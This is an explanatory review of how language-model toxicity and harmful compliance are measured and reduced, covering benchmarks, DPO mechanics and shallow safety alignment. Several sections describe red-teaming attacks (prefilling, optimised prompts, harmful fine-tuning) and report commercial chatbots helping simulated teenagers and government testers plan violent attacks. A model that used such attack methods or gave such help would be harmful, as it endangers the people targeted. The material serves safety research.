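# Reducing toxic and harmful output from language models: post-hoc safety methods and intervention during pretraining

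## Toxic and harmful output, and how it is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats. It learns those probabilities from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, which includes slurs, threats and instructions for hurting people. A model trained on such text can produce all of these. Developers have mostly dealt with this after the model is trained, by training it further to change its behaviour and by putting filters around it. A smaller body of research studies interventions during pretraining, when the model first learns from text. Comparing the two approaches requires some agreement on what counts as toxic or harmful output and how to measure it, and researchers agree on this less than the precise percentages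 in their papers suggest.

### From raw text to a product

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Developers run text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it predicts each next token a little better. The result is a base model, which can continue a news story or a forum thread but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Safety measures at this stage change the text or the training objective. For example, developers can remove, rewrite or label documents that a classifier judges harmful.

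Next, developers fine-tune the base model on requests paired with example answers, and the model begins to follow instructions. To make it safer, they include examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Preference training usually follows. People, or another model in their place, compare answers to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the answers they preferred. If they favour the safer answers, the model shifts towards safer answers. Safety post-training is the part of this further training that teaches a model to avoid or refuse harmful output.

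Once the model is in use, its parameters stay fixed, so developers rely on methods that don't change them. They can run a guard classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful prompts or answers, or shift the model's internal activations as it generates text. Commercial developers also told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they monitor for violations of their policies, and one said that it restricts the users responsible. Most companies combine several of these methods. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a statement from SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, that lists safety components in training, moderation techniques and built-in refusals. Every method applied after pretraining, including refusal training and filtering, counts as post-hoc.

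Where a safety measure is applied matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes. The download does not include the developer's filters, and anyone who has the parameters can train them further.

### Rude is one thing, harmful another

Toxicity means rude, hateful or threatening language, usually scored from 0 to 1 by a classifier. Harmful compliance means giving help that the model should refuse under a safety policy, whatever the tone. A response can easily have one without the other. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that in late 2025 the DeepSeek chatbot ended a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle with the words “Happy (and safe) shooting!”, although the user had signalled an interest in violence. Those words contain nothing rude for a toxicity classifier to detect. A correct answer to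 an algebra problem that is full of swearing would be highly toxic but give no harmful help.

So a method can reduce one and leave the other where it was. Stripping slurs from the training text might make a model less abusive without touching what it has learned about explosives, and a model that reliably declines questions about explosives might still finish a bigoted sentence if someone supplies the first half. Researchers do not always keep this straight. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the most popular toxicity classifier, and they describe a recurring pattern in which a paper poses a question about hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models and then answers it with a toxicity score, without noting the gap. Even the nearer of those concepts can be out of reach. In one study they cite,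 the classifier's scores on tweets by members of the US Congress never got above an F1 of 0.33 against human judgements of incivility. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that deserved the flag with the share of deserving items that got one; its maximum is 1.)

### Measuring toxicity

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, the standard test for toxicity, from sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored each sentence with the Perspective API, a free online classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, then drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and used the first half of each as a prompt. The roughly 100,000 prompts average under twelve tokens, and about 22,000 of them score 0.5 or more for toxicity on their own. The test suits base models because they can continue an unfinished sentence even though they cannot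 yet follow instructions.

For each prompt Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, scored them all with Perspective, and reported two numbers. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at or above 0.5. A small example with two prompts and four continuations each shows how these differ from a plain average:

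| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Mean | Maximum | Any at or above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.4 | No |
| Both | | 0.25 | 0.5 (average of the two) | Half the prompts |

Mean toxicity seems low at 0.25, but expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability are both 0.5. Toxicity probability can also change sharply with a single score. If prompt A's worst continuation had scored 0.49 instead of 0.6, toxicity probability would have dropped to zero, while the mean would have fallen only to 0.24. Sampling more continuations per prompt can only raise the two worst-case figures, so results from 10 samples per prompt are not directly comparable with results from 25.

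On non-toxic prompts, the five models that Gehman and colleagues tested had toxicity probabilities between 0.44 and 0.60. GPT-3, the largest, scored 0.50 on these prompts and 0.87 on toxic ones. This means that half of the non-toxic prompts led GPT-3 to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. If each of those prompts produced exactly one, 2% of all continuations of non-toxic prompts would be toxic. The share could also be much higher, and the metric cannot show whether it is. Even 2% would be a lot for a product that answers millions of people.

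Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic. The harmless-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as “full of”.

The experiment also gave early evidence of where the toxicity comes from. Without a prompt, a model writing in the style of Wikipedia produced markedly less toxic text than the others, and GPT-1, trained on a collection of books that scored high for toxicity, produced more. Gehman and colleagues took this to suggest that models acquire toxicity from their pretraining data. With prompts, the Wikipedia model's advantage mostly disappeared (0.44 against 0.50 for the same model set to web text), so toxicity also depends on the prompt. The test remained in use after all five models became obsolete.

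Offensive text often contains no offensive words. *ToxiGen* (2022) addresses this problem with a collection of more than 274,000 statements mentioning 13 minority groups, balanced between toxic and benign for each group. The toxic statements are mostly implicit. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) describes how GPT-3 was prompted with demonstrations to write the statements, with a toxicity classifier in the generation loop as an adversary to elicit sentences that classifiers misjudge. Human annotators mistook 90.5% of the machine-written examples they saw for human writing. The collection was created to test and improve classifiers, and fine-tuning on it improved existing ones on three sets of human-written text. Researchers have since also used its statements as prompts for language models.

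### The trouble with the scorer

People cannot read millions of continuations, so researchers score them with a classifier, which in most of the literature was Perspective. In the survey by Hartmann and colleagues, 61 papers used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter pretraining data. Its weaknesses therefore affect much of the evidence on toxicity.

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity ratings with their own. On 100 web documents, the two agreed 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. The samples are small, but Perspective matched their ratings less closely on machine-written text, which is what the benchmark uses it to score.

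Perspective also makes systematic errors. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Without that context, quoting a slur to condemn it looks much like using it. Hartmann and colleagues summarize findings that Perspective labels counterspeech (replies that push back against hate) as hateful, over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and misses implicit hate that depends on background knowledge. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

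A toxicity classifier's errors can distort comparisons of safety methods when the same classifier is used to filter the training data and score the model. Suppose developers use Perspective for both. If it wrongly flags ordinary sentences in a dialect, those sentences are removed from the pretraining text, the model writes less in that dialect, and its toxicity score improves. The improvement is partly due to Perspective's mistakes, which can't be detected from the score. Hartmann and colleagues trace this loop through some of the field's most influential resources, including RealToxicityPrompts, but acknowledge that their evidence for how much it distorts results is qualitative.

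Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. Gehman and colleagues treated 0.5 as an even chance that a text is toxic, reasoning that Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic, which resembles no real body of text. They argue that a score therefore reflects the classifier's confidence under an artificial assumption, not how common or severe toxicity is. They seem to be right, which would make the 0.5 threshold a convention. Researchers can still rank two models by scoring both with the same classifier on the same day.

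Scoring on the same day matters because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers or a change log. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, although their text was unchanged. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite. Toxicity scores from 2020 and 2023 are therefore not directly comparable.

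Jigsaw will keep Perspective active only until December 31, 2026, and took requests for access only until February of that year, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so old results can still be inspected, but nobody will be able to use it to score new text. They find no satisfactory replacement. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and reproduces its notion of toxicity; its documentation warns that profanity scores as toxic “regardless of the tone or the intent of the author”. OpenAI's free moderation service uses a single model name, and the model behind it may change from one month to the next. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers alongside them. They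 add that Perspective's faults are so well documented partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors did.

### Measuring harmful compliance

Tests of harmful compliance start from a list of requests that a model ought to refuse. The main result is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = harmful prompts that get a harmful answer ÷ all harmful prompts tried

A model that gives harmful answers to 30 of 200 harmful requests has an attack success rate (ASR) of 15%, and a lower rate is safer. The "attack" may be the plain request or a disguised version meant to get past the model's training.

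Studies often use the same few lists of test requests. AdvBench, from 2023, contains about 500 harmful instructions, and much early work on attacks relied on it. JailbreakBench, from 2024, is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours and 100 benign ones on matching topics. The benign ones test for over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. Attack success rate (ASR) alone would miss this failure, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

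*HarmBench* (2024) is the most elaborate of them. It was built to standardise evaluations that each used their own prompts and scoring, and its first round covered 18 methods of automated red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures) and 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes how the benchmark classifies behaviours by subject, such as cybercrime, misinformation or chemical and biological harm, and by form, as standard, contextual, copyright or multimodal requests. Contextual requests place the harmful aim inside a realistic personal or narrative setting, which raises attack success rates substantially.

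A person or a program must still decide whether each answer is harmful. Early studies often searched the answer for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as a successful attack. This is fast, but it counts gibberish and unusually worded refusals as successful attacks, and it counts an answer that apologises and then helps anyway as safe. HarmBench includes a language model trained to approximate human verdicts, which agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does, according to the same review. Such models improve on phrase matching because they assess the whole answer. They still make errors, however, so an ASR of 3% under one judge may not be better than 5% under another.

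The choice of attack changes the attack success rate (ASR) even more. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 leading models and got success rates of 2% to 65% with single prompts and 8% to 88% over several turns of conversation (Geller, *Leading AI models are more vulnerable to malicious prompts than vendors claim*). Readers can learn very little from an ASR without knowing which prompts, attack and judge produced it.

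Base models need different tests because they may respond to a harmful instruction by rambling or producing more instructions. A low ASR then means only that the model failed to answer. Researchers who want to measure the effect of pretraining alone therefore write the prompt as the opening of a text and judge the continuation, much as RealToxicityPrompts does. Others first give each base model the same brief instruction tuning, then test it. Results from the two methods are not directly comparable, because the tuning itself may change how readily the model complies with requests.

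### Ten chatbots on the market

Commercial chatbots still produce harmful output despite years of safety post-training and filtering. In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, tested ten chatbots popular with teenagers: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. CCDH published the findings as *Killer Apps* on 11 March 2026.

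The testers set up accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and tested 18 scenarios, nine for each country, including school shootings, stabbings, political assassinations, and bombings with political or religious motives. In each scenario, they posed as a clearly distressed teenager, asked about past violence, and then asked about targets and weapons (The Indian Express, *From school maps to metal shrapnel*). The tests produced more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026).

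The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the ten chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time on average and discouraged it in 12% of cases. Eight of them gave advice on targets or weapons in more than half of their responses, and Perplexity did so in all of its responses. ChatGPT showed one user a map of a high school campus. Character.AI went beyond assistance and encouraged violence in seven instances.

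beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reprints the key findings, which describe Claude and My AI as having “consistently refused”, but HuffPost Greece's *Έρευνα* gives refusal rates of 68% for Claude and 54% for My AI. Even Claude, the best performer, did not refuse in about a third of cases, though not refusing is not necessarily the same as helping. Claude was also the only chatbot that regularly tried to dissuade the user.

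Gizmodo reasonably judged the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. Seven hundred responses across ten products come to about 70 each, so My AI's 54% is uncertain by some twelve percentage points either way, and by more if responses within a scenario resemble one another. The test also covers whole products, so it cannot separate a weakness in a model's training from a missing filter. The products have also changed. Meta told CNN that it had applied a fix, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's safety features, and Google and OpenAI said they had moved to newer models. Despite these limits, a product that helped every time still failed the test, and the gap between Perplexity and Claude is far too large to be due to chance.

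In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested how well safeguards hold up against people determined to get past them. They obtained usable attack-planning information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours of testing on each, although all four had at first triggered safeguards such as refusals. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO accepted that the trials were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between the platforms. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and said that it generally got more refusals and safer alternatives, but that nobody outside the company had verified this result.

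## What safety post-training changes inside a model

GAO's tests showed that the four chatbots could still give information about planning an attack after safety training. To find out what such training changes, researchers compare a model's parameters, internal activations and token probabilities before and after it. Much of this work concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular form of preference training with a simple objective.

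### The DPO loss

Preference training used to take two steps. Developers trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which people preferred. In safety training the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply. Training minimises this loss:

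L = −E[ log σ( β · log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.
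- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all training examples.

Each logarithm measures how far training has moved the probability of one answer. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was and the rejected answer less likely. It depends only on these changes, so it starts at 0.693 even if the reference model already gave the preferred answer a thousand times more often than the rejected one.

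The reference terms come from the older reinforcement-learning objective, which maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π₀. KL divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero when they are the same, so every departure from the reference model has a price and must earn enough reward to cover it. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem:

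π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Solving for r gives β · log(π*/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels that term and leaves the expression inside the DPO loss. The best model under this objective is the old one with its probabilities reweighted. Since the exponential of a finite reward is never zero, a harmful answer that was possible before training remains possible after it.

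With a large β, the loss can become small while the model's output probabilities are still close to the reference model's. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the loss is now 0.223, and the example's weight in the next update has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. With β = 0.1, the loss is still 0.626 and the weight is 0.465, so the example counts almost as much as before. The loss doesn't directly limit how far the parameters move, although in practice they move very little.

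### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic and then examined what had changed inside it. The model was already old and small, with 24 layers, which made it practical to inspect.

As GPT-2 processes a token, it maintains a list of 1,024 numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream, and its final state determines the probabilities of the next token. Every layer includes a block of 4,096 neurons, known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A neuron has a key vector, which determines when it activates, and a value vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation:

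block output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

In this formula, x is the stream as it enters the block, kᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's key and value vectors, and f is a fixed function that is near zero unless x points roughly in the direction of kᵢ. Each value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, so a neuron whose value vector promotes slurs will make them more likely whenever it activates.

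To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that separates toxic from non-toxic text along a single direction in the residual stream. They used 561,808 labelled comments from Jigsaw, and the probe classified 94% of the held-out ones correctly. They selected the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the probe's and checked which tokens each promoted. One promoted swear words, another insults such as "delusional" and "hypocritical", and another sexual terms.

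That evidence is only a correlation, so they also intervened on the model to test for causation. On 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2's continuations had an average toxicity of 0.453. Subtracting one toxic vector from the final layer lowered this to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245, with a small loss of fluency.

The DPO dataset contained 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the non-toxic continuation normally and the toxic one while a steering method pushed it towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and cut toxicity to 0.208. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

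DPO hardly changed the model's parameters. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version (1 means the same direction). The toxic value vectors activated less because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to what Lee and colleagues call an offset, a consistent shift that moves the residual stream away from the regions where the toxic neurons activate.

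The offset arises from inactive neurons. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero, so it adds a small multiple of its value vector with the sign reversed. DPO shifted many of these value vectors in the direction opposite to the offset, so reversing the sign makes those shifts contribute to the offset.

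Lee and colleagues then tested whether the toxic neurons could still cause toxic output. They made seven of them easier to activate and left the rest of the trained model unchanged. Average toxicity rose back to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's capability for toxic text rather than removed it.

They suspect that the changes were so small and widely spread because of the KL term, and cite an earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues in which fine-tuning without such a term produced localised changes in the late layers. The KL term can't fully explain the result, because it constrains the model's outputs and leaves its parameters free. A short training run also tends to leave parameters close to their starting values. The design of the DPO experiment also favoured a neat result, because the probe used to identify the toxic vectors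 was also used to steer the toxic training examples, so DPO trained against almost the same direction that was being studied.

### Toxicity has no single address

This explanation is less clear-cut for newer models. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three more recent models. Then, in each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and left the other neurons unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by reducing those neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

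| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Toxicity after DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

These scores come from Detoxify, so they do not match the Perspective scores Lee and colleagues reported. In the table, the toxic neurons always account for less than a quarter of the reduction, and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma.

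The rest comes from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of them contributed less to the toxic direction and the remainder contributed more, so the overall reduction is the difference between two large sums. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Neurons that point towards toxicity became less active, and those that point away became more active. Changing all four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO did on GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much on Llama and Gemma. Some of that success follows from how the neurons were chosen, since the groups contain only those whose shifts under DPO had reduced toxicity.

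This revises the location of the change more than its nature. In all four models, the value vectors before and after DPO again had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so training still left the original mechanisms nearly intact. But the explanation that a few neurons hold the toxicity and training bypasses them fits a 2019 model much better than its successors.

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, also found no consistent location for toxicity across models. They compared how five models of roughly one to three billion parameters responded internally to toxic and neutral prompts. In Qwen2.5, the largest differences were in the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 5. In Llama-3.2-3B, they were in layers 19 to 23, in both the MLP blocks and the attention components, which carry information between tokens. The Qwen result is based on activations and the Llama result on gradients (how strongly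 the output would respond to small changes), so the different methods may explain part of the contrast.

Beniwal and Singh say toxicity is dispersed and hard to localise, although their conclusion also suggests that toxic knowledge is "localized rather than distributed". Their results fit the first claim better. Editing the MLP blocks reduced unsafe output modestly, from 37.8% to 32.2% in one Llama configuration. A much stronger edit reduced it to zero but raised perplexity from 22 to more than 9,000, which means the model was producing gibberish. One safety classifier flagged 37.8% of the unedited Llama model's answers, while another flagged only 2.2%. Some of the layers the paper highlights may also react to toxic prompts but play no part in producing toxic text.

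Refusal, by contrast, appears to depend on a small part of the network, according to research that Yang and colleagues cite.

### The first few tokens

Safety training can also be uneven along the length of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and paired each with a harmful answer from another model. Then they moved along each answer one token at a time and asked how differently the two versions would continue from that point. The measure was KL divergence at position k:

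D(k) = Σ over all tokens v of p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

p(v) is the probability the chat model assigns to v as the next token, given the instruction and the answer so far, and q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Deep into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions resembled those of a model with no safety training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

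The chat models' refusals were formulaic. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and Gemma with "I am unable" on 96.7%. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with such a refusal phrase, the models mostly went on to refuse. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for base Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for base Gemma. Pretraining had already taught the models how a refusal continues, so a model that learns to produce the opening needs to learn little more.

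Ordinary training does little to prevent this shortcut. People who write example answers don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse mid-sentence, so the model gets no examples of how to recover. In reinforcement learning the model is scored on its own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, harmful openings become too rare to be penalized. The DPO loss depends on the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by suppressing only its first token.

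The chat models in this comparison had also learned to follow instructions and to write in a certain style, so some of the divergence at the start of an answer must come from that. But style is unlikely to explain what happened under attack. The success rate of prefilling attacks, which exploit this weakness, rose from near zero to more than 50% against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Why the effect fades along an answer

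Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, trace the pattern to the training signal. Language models train on a loss that is a sum over positions, L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the token at position t. The strength of the signal from that position is the size of its gradient, the set of small parameter changes that would make yₜ more likely:

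G(t) = ‖ ∂ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / ∂θ ‖

where θ stands for the parameters. Bach and colleagues argue that G(t) shrinks as t grows, for two reasons. A late token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient, and an early token influences every later prediction, so it collects gradient from many terms of the loss. They add that errors build up. If εᵢ is the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models at position i, and I(i→t) is how strongly position i affects the prediction at t, the accumulated error at t is the sum of εᵢ · I(i→t) over all earlier positions.

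This derivation is weak. A transformer passes every position through the same layers, with the same parameters, so a late token is no further from the parameters than an early one. The error formula also treats divergence from the base model as misalignment, while elsewhere in the same work a large divergence is the sign that safety training has taken effect. Bach and colleagues define G(t) but plot only KL divergence and token counts by position. Qi and colleagues did measure gradients by position, during fine-tuning that undid a model's safety, and found them largest at the first tokens.

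Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a simpler explanation for the same fading, which is that a model learns little from a token it already predicts with high probability. When a model assigns probability p to the correct token, the training gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p, so it is 0.9 when p is 0.1 and 0.05 when p is 0.95. After "I cannot help", the base model can already predict much of what follows. Formally, if the probability of the next token exceeds 1 − ε beyond some position, the gradient of the next-token probabilities there is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant that depends on the network.

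This agrees well with the finding that base models kept refusing once they had a refusal to continue. The evidence for the near-certainty that the proof assumes is weaker. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities on 256 harmful instructions and found that they rose steeply after the opening tokens, but they treat values around 0.5 as support. With ε = 0.5, the bound becomes C, which is almost uninformative. The explanation probably holds as a tendency, with the model still learning something from later tokens, but less than from the opening ones.

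Bach and colleagues also propose a way to find places that safety training missed. They call a token *base-favored* if the base model gives it a higher probability than the safety-trained model does in the same context. In harmful contexts, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first three positions and 35 from position 15 onwards, compared with about 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. They read this as evidence that safety training shifts a model's general style, but incompletely.

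The number of base-favored tokens is a questionable measure of that. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever two models' predictions differ, each model must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. A position that safety training did not change would have no base-favored tokens, so a falling count could just as well mean that training changed less. Bach and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some differences may come from the different releases.

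Their remedy works better than the theory behind it. They used 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and penalised the scores of the 100 most base-favored tokens in each context. At the same time, they trained the model to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the effect of safety training. The teacher's score for each token is 1.2 times the chat model's score minus 0.2 times the base model's. School mathematics problems helped preserve general ability. The table gives the success rate of prefilling attacks and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

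| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% | 73.0 | 72.7 |

The gains are large and come with almost no loss of knowledge, but an attack that works 44% of the time is still a serious problem. On Llama-2, the method barely improved on the training data that Qi and colleagues had devised a year earlier, which cut the success rate of prefilling attacks to 0.8%. The exaggerated teacher alone might explain much of the benefit, whatever role base-favored tokens play.

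### If the mechanism remains, does the behaviour return?

The toxic vectors remain in the trained model, but its toxicity does not necessarily return. Lee and colleagues restored it by editing the network. Without the edit, the trained model's toxicity stayed at 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke it. Anyone with an open-weight model can make such edits, but a user of a commercial chatbot cannot. Seven neurons also seem unlikely to control toxicity on their own in Llama or Gemma, where the 256 most toxic neurons account for about 3% of DPO's effect.

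A fairer test keeps the pretrained model fixed and varies the safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples, in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. There were only 256 of them. Half the time the refusal came at the start as usual, and half the time it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Harmless instructions, with the model's own earlier answers, kept its general behaviour in place. The divergence from the base model now stayed high much further into harmful answers, and attack success rates fell:

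| Class of attack | Test prompts | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised prompts | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised prompts | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model going from 51.8% to 49.5%. Nothing was removed from the pretrained network, yet the success rate for the same class of attack fell from 57% to 4.5%. A model can therefore keep a capability but show it much less often. Attackers can still draw it out, since optimised prompts worked 19% of the time.

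Even retraining on harmful data does not always restore harmful behaviour. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original chat model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. It rose to only 4.6% when the training loss kept the probabilities of each answer's first five tokens close to their original values. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this constraint, but anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can leave it out.

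There is also evidence that models detect harm well past the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined internal activations partway through harmful answers and reports that harmful and harmless cases became easier to tell apart the deeper the answer went. The signal was strong only at special tokens inserted into the answer, of the kind that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and faint at the words the model had just written. The link between detecting harm and refusing is therefore the shallow part, and it seems more promising to repair than a failure to detect harm would be.

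Some fixes keep DPO but change the training schedule. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO did, with the same kind of preference data. Standard DPO had some effect even between token positions 20 and 100, where mean suppression across three models was 3.3, but the staged version raised it to 9.0.

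Circuit breakers act on a model's internal states instead of on the wording of a refusal. Training alters the representations that accompany harmful output so that they disrupt generation when they arise. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that the method cut the success rate of optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 44.5% to 2.5%. It also shows that the model's representations diverge from the original's during a harmful answer. Developers could monitor that divergence and stop generation when it appears. Leaving refusal examples out of the data meant to preserve normal behaviour made the model more robust but less capable. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate with a stronger class of attack and argued that the robustness claims may be too high, but acknowledged that the result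 might not carry over to more realistic attacks.

OpenAI has changed its safety training to focus on whether the answer is safe, rather than on the intent behind the request as in refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method. The model first learns from examples that reason about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards help, including indirect help such as a safe alternative. The model can give general information in response to a dual-use question, one with both legitimate and harmful applications, while withholding the operational detail.

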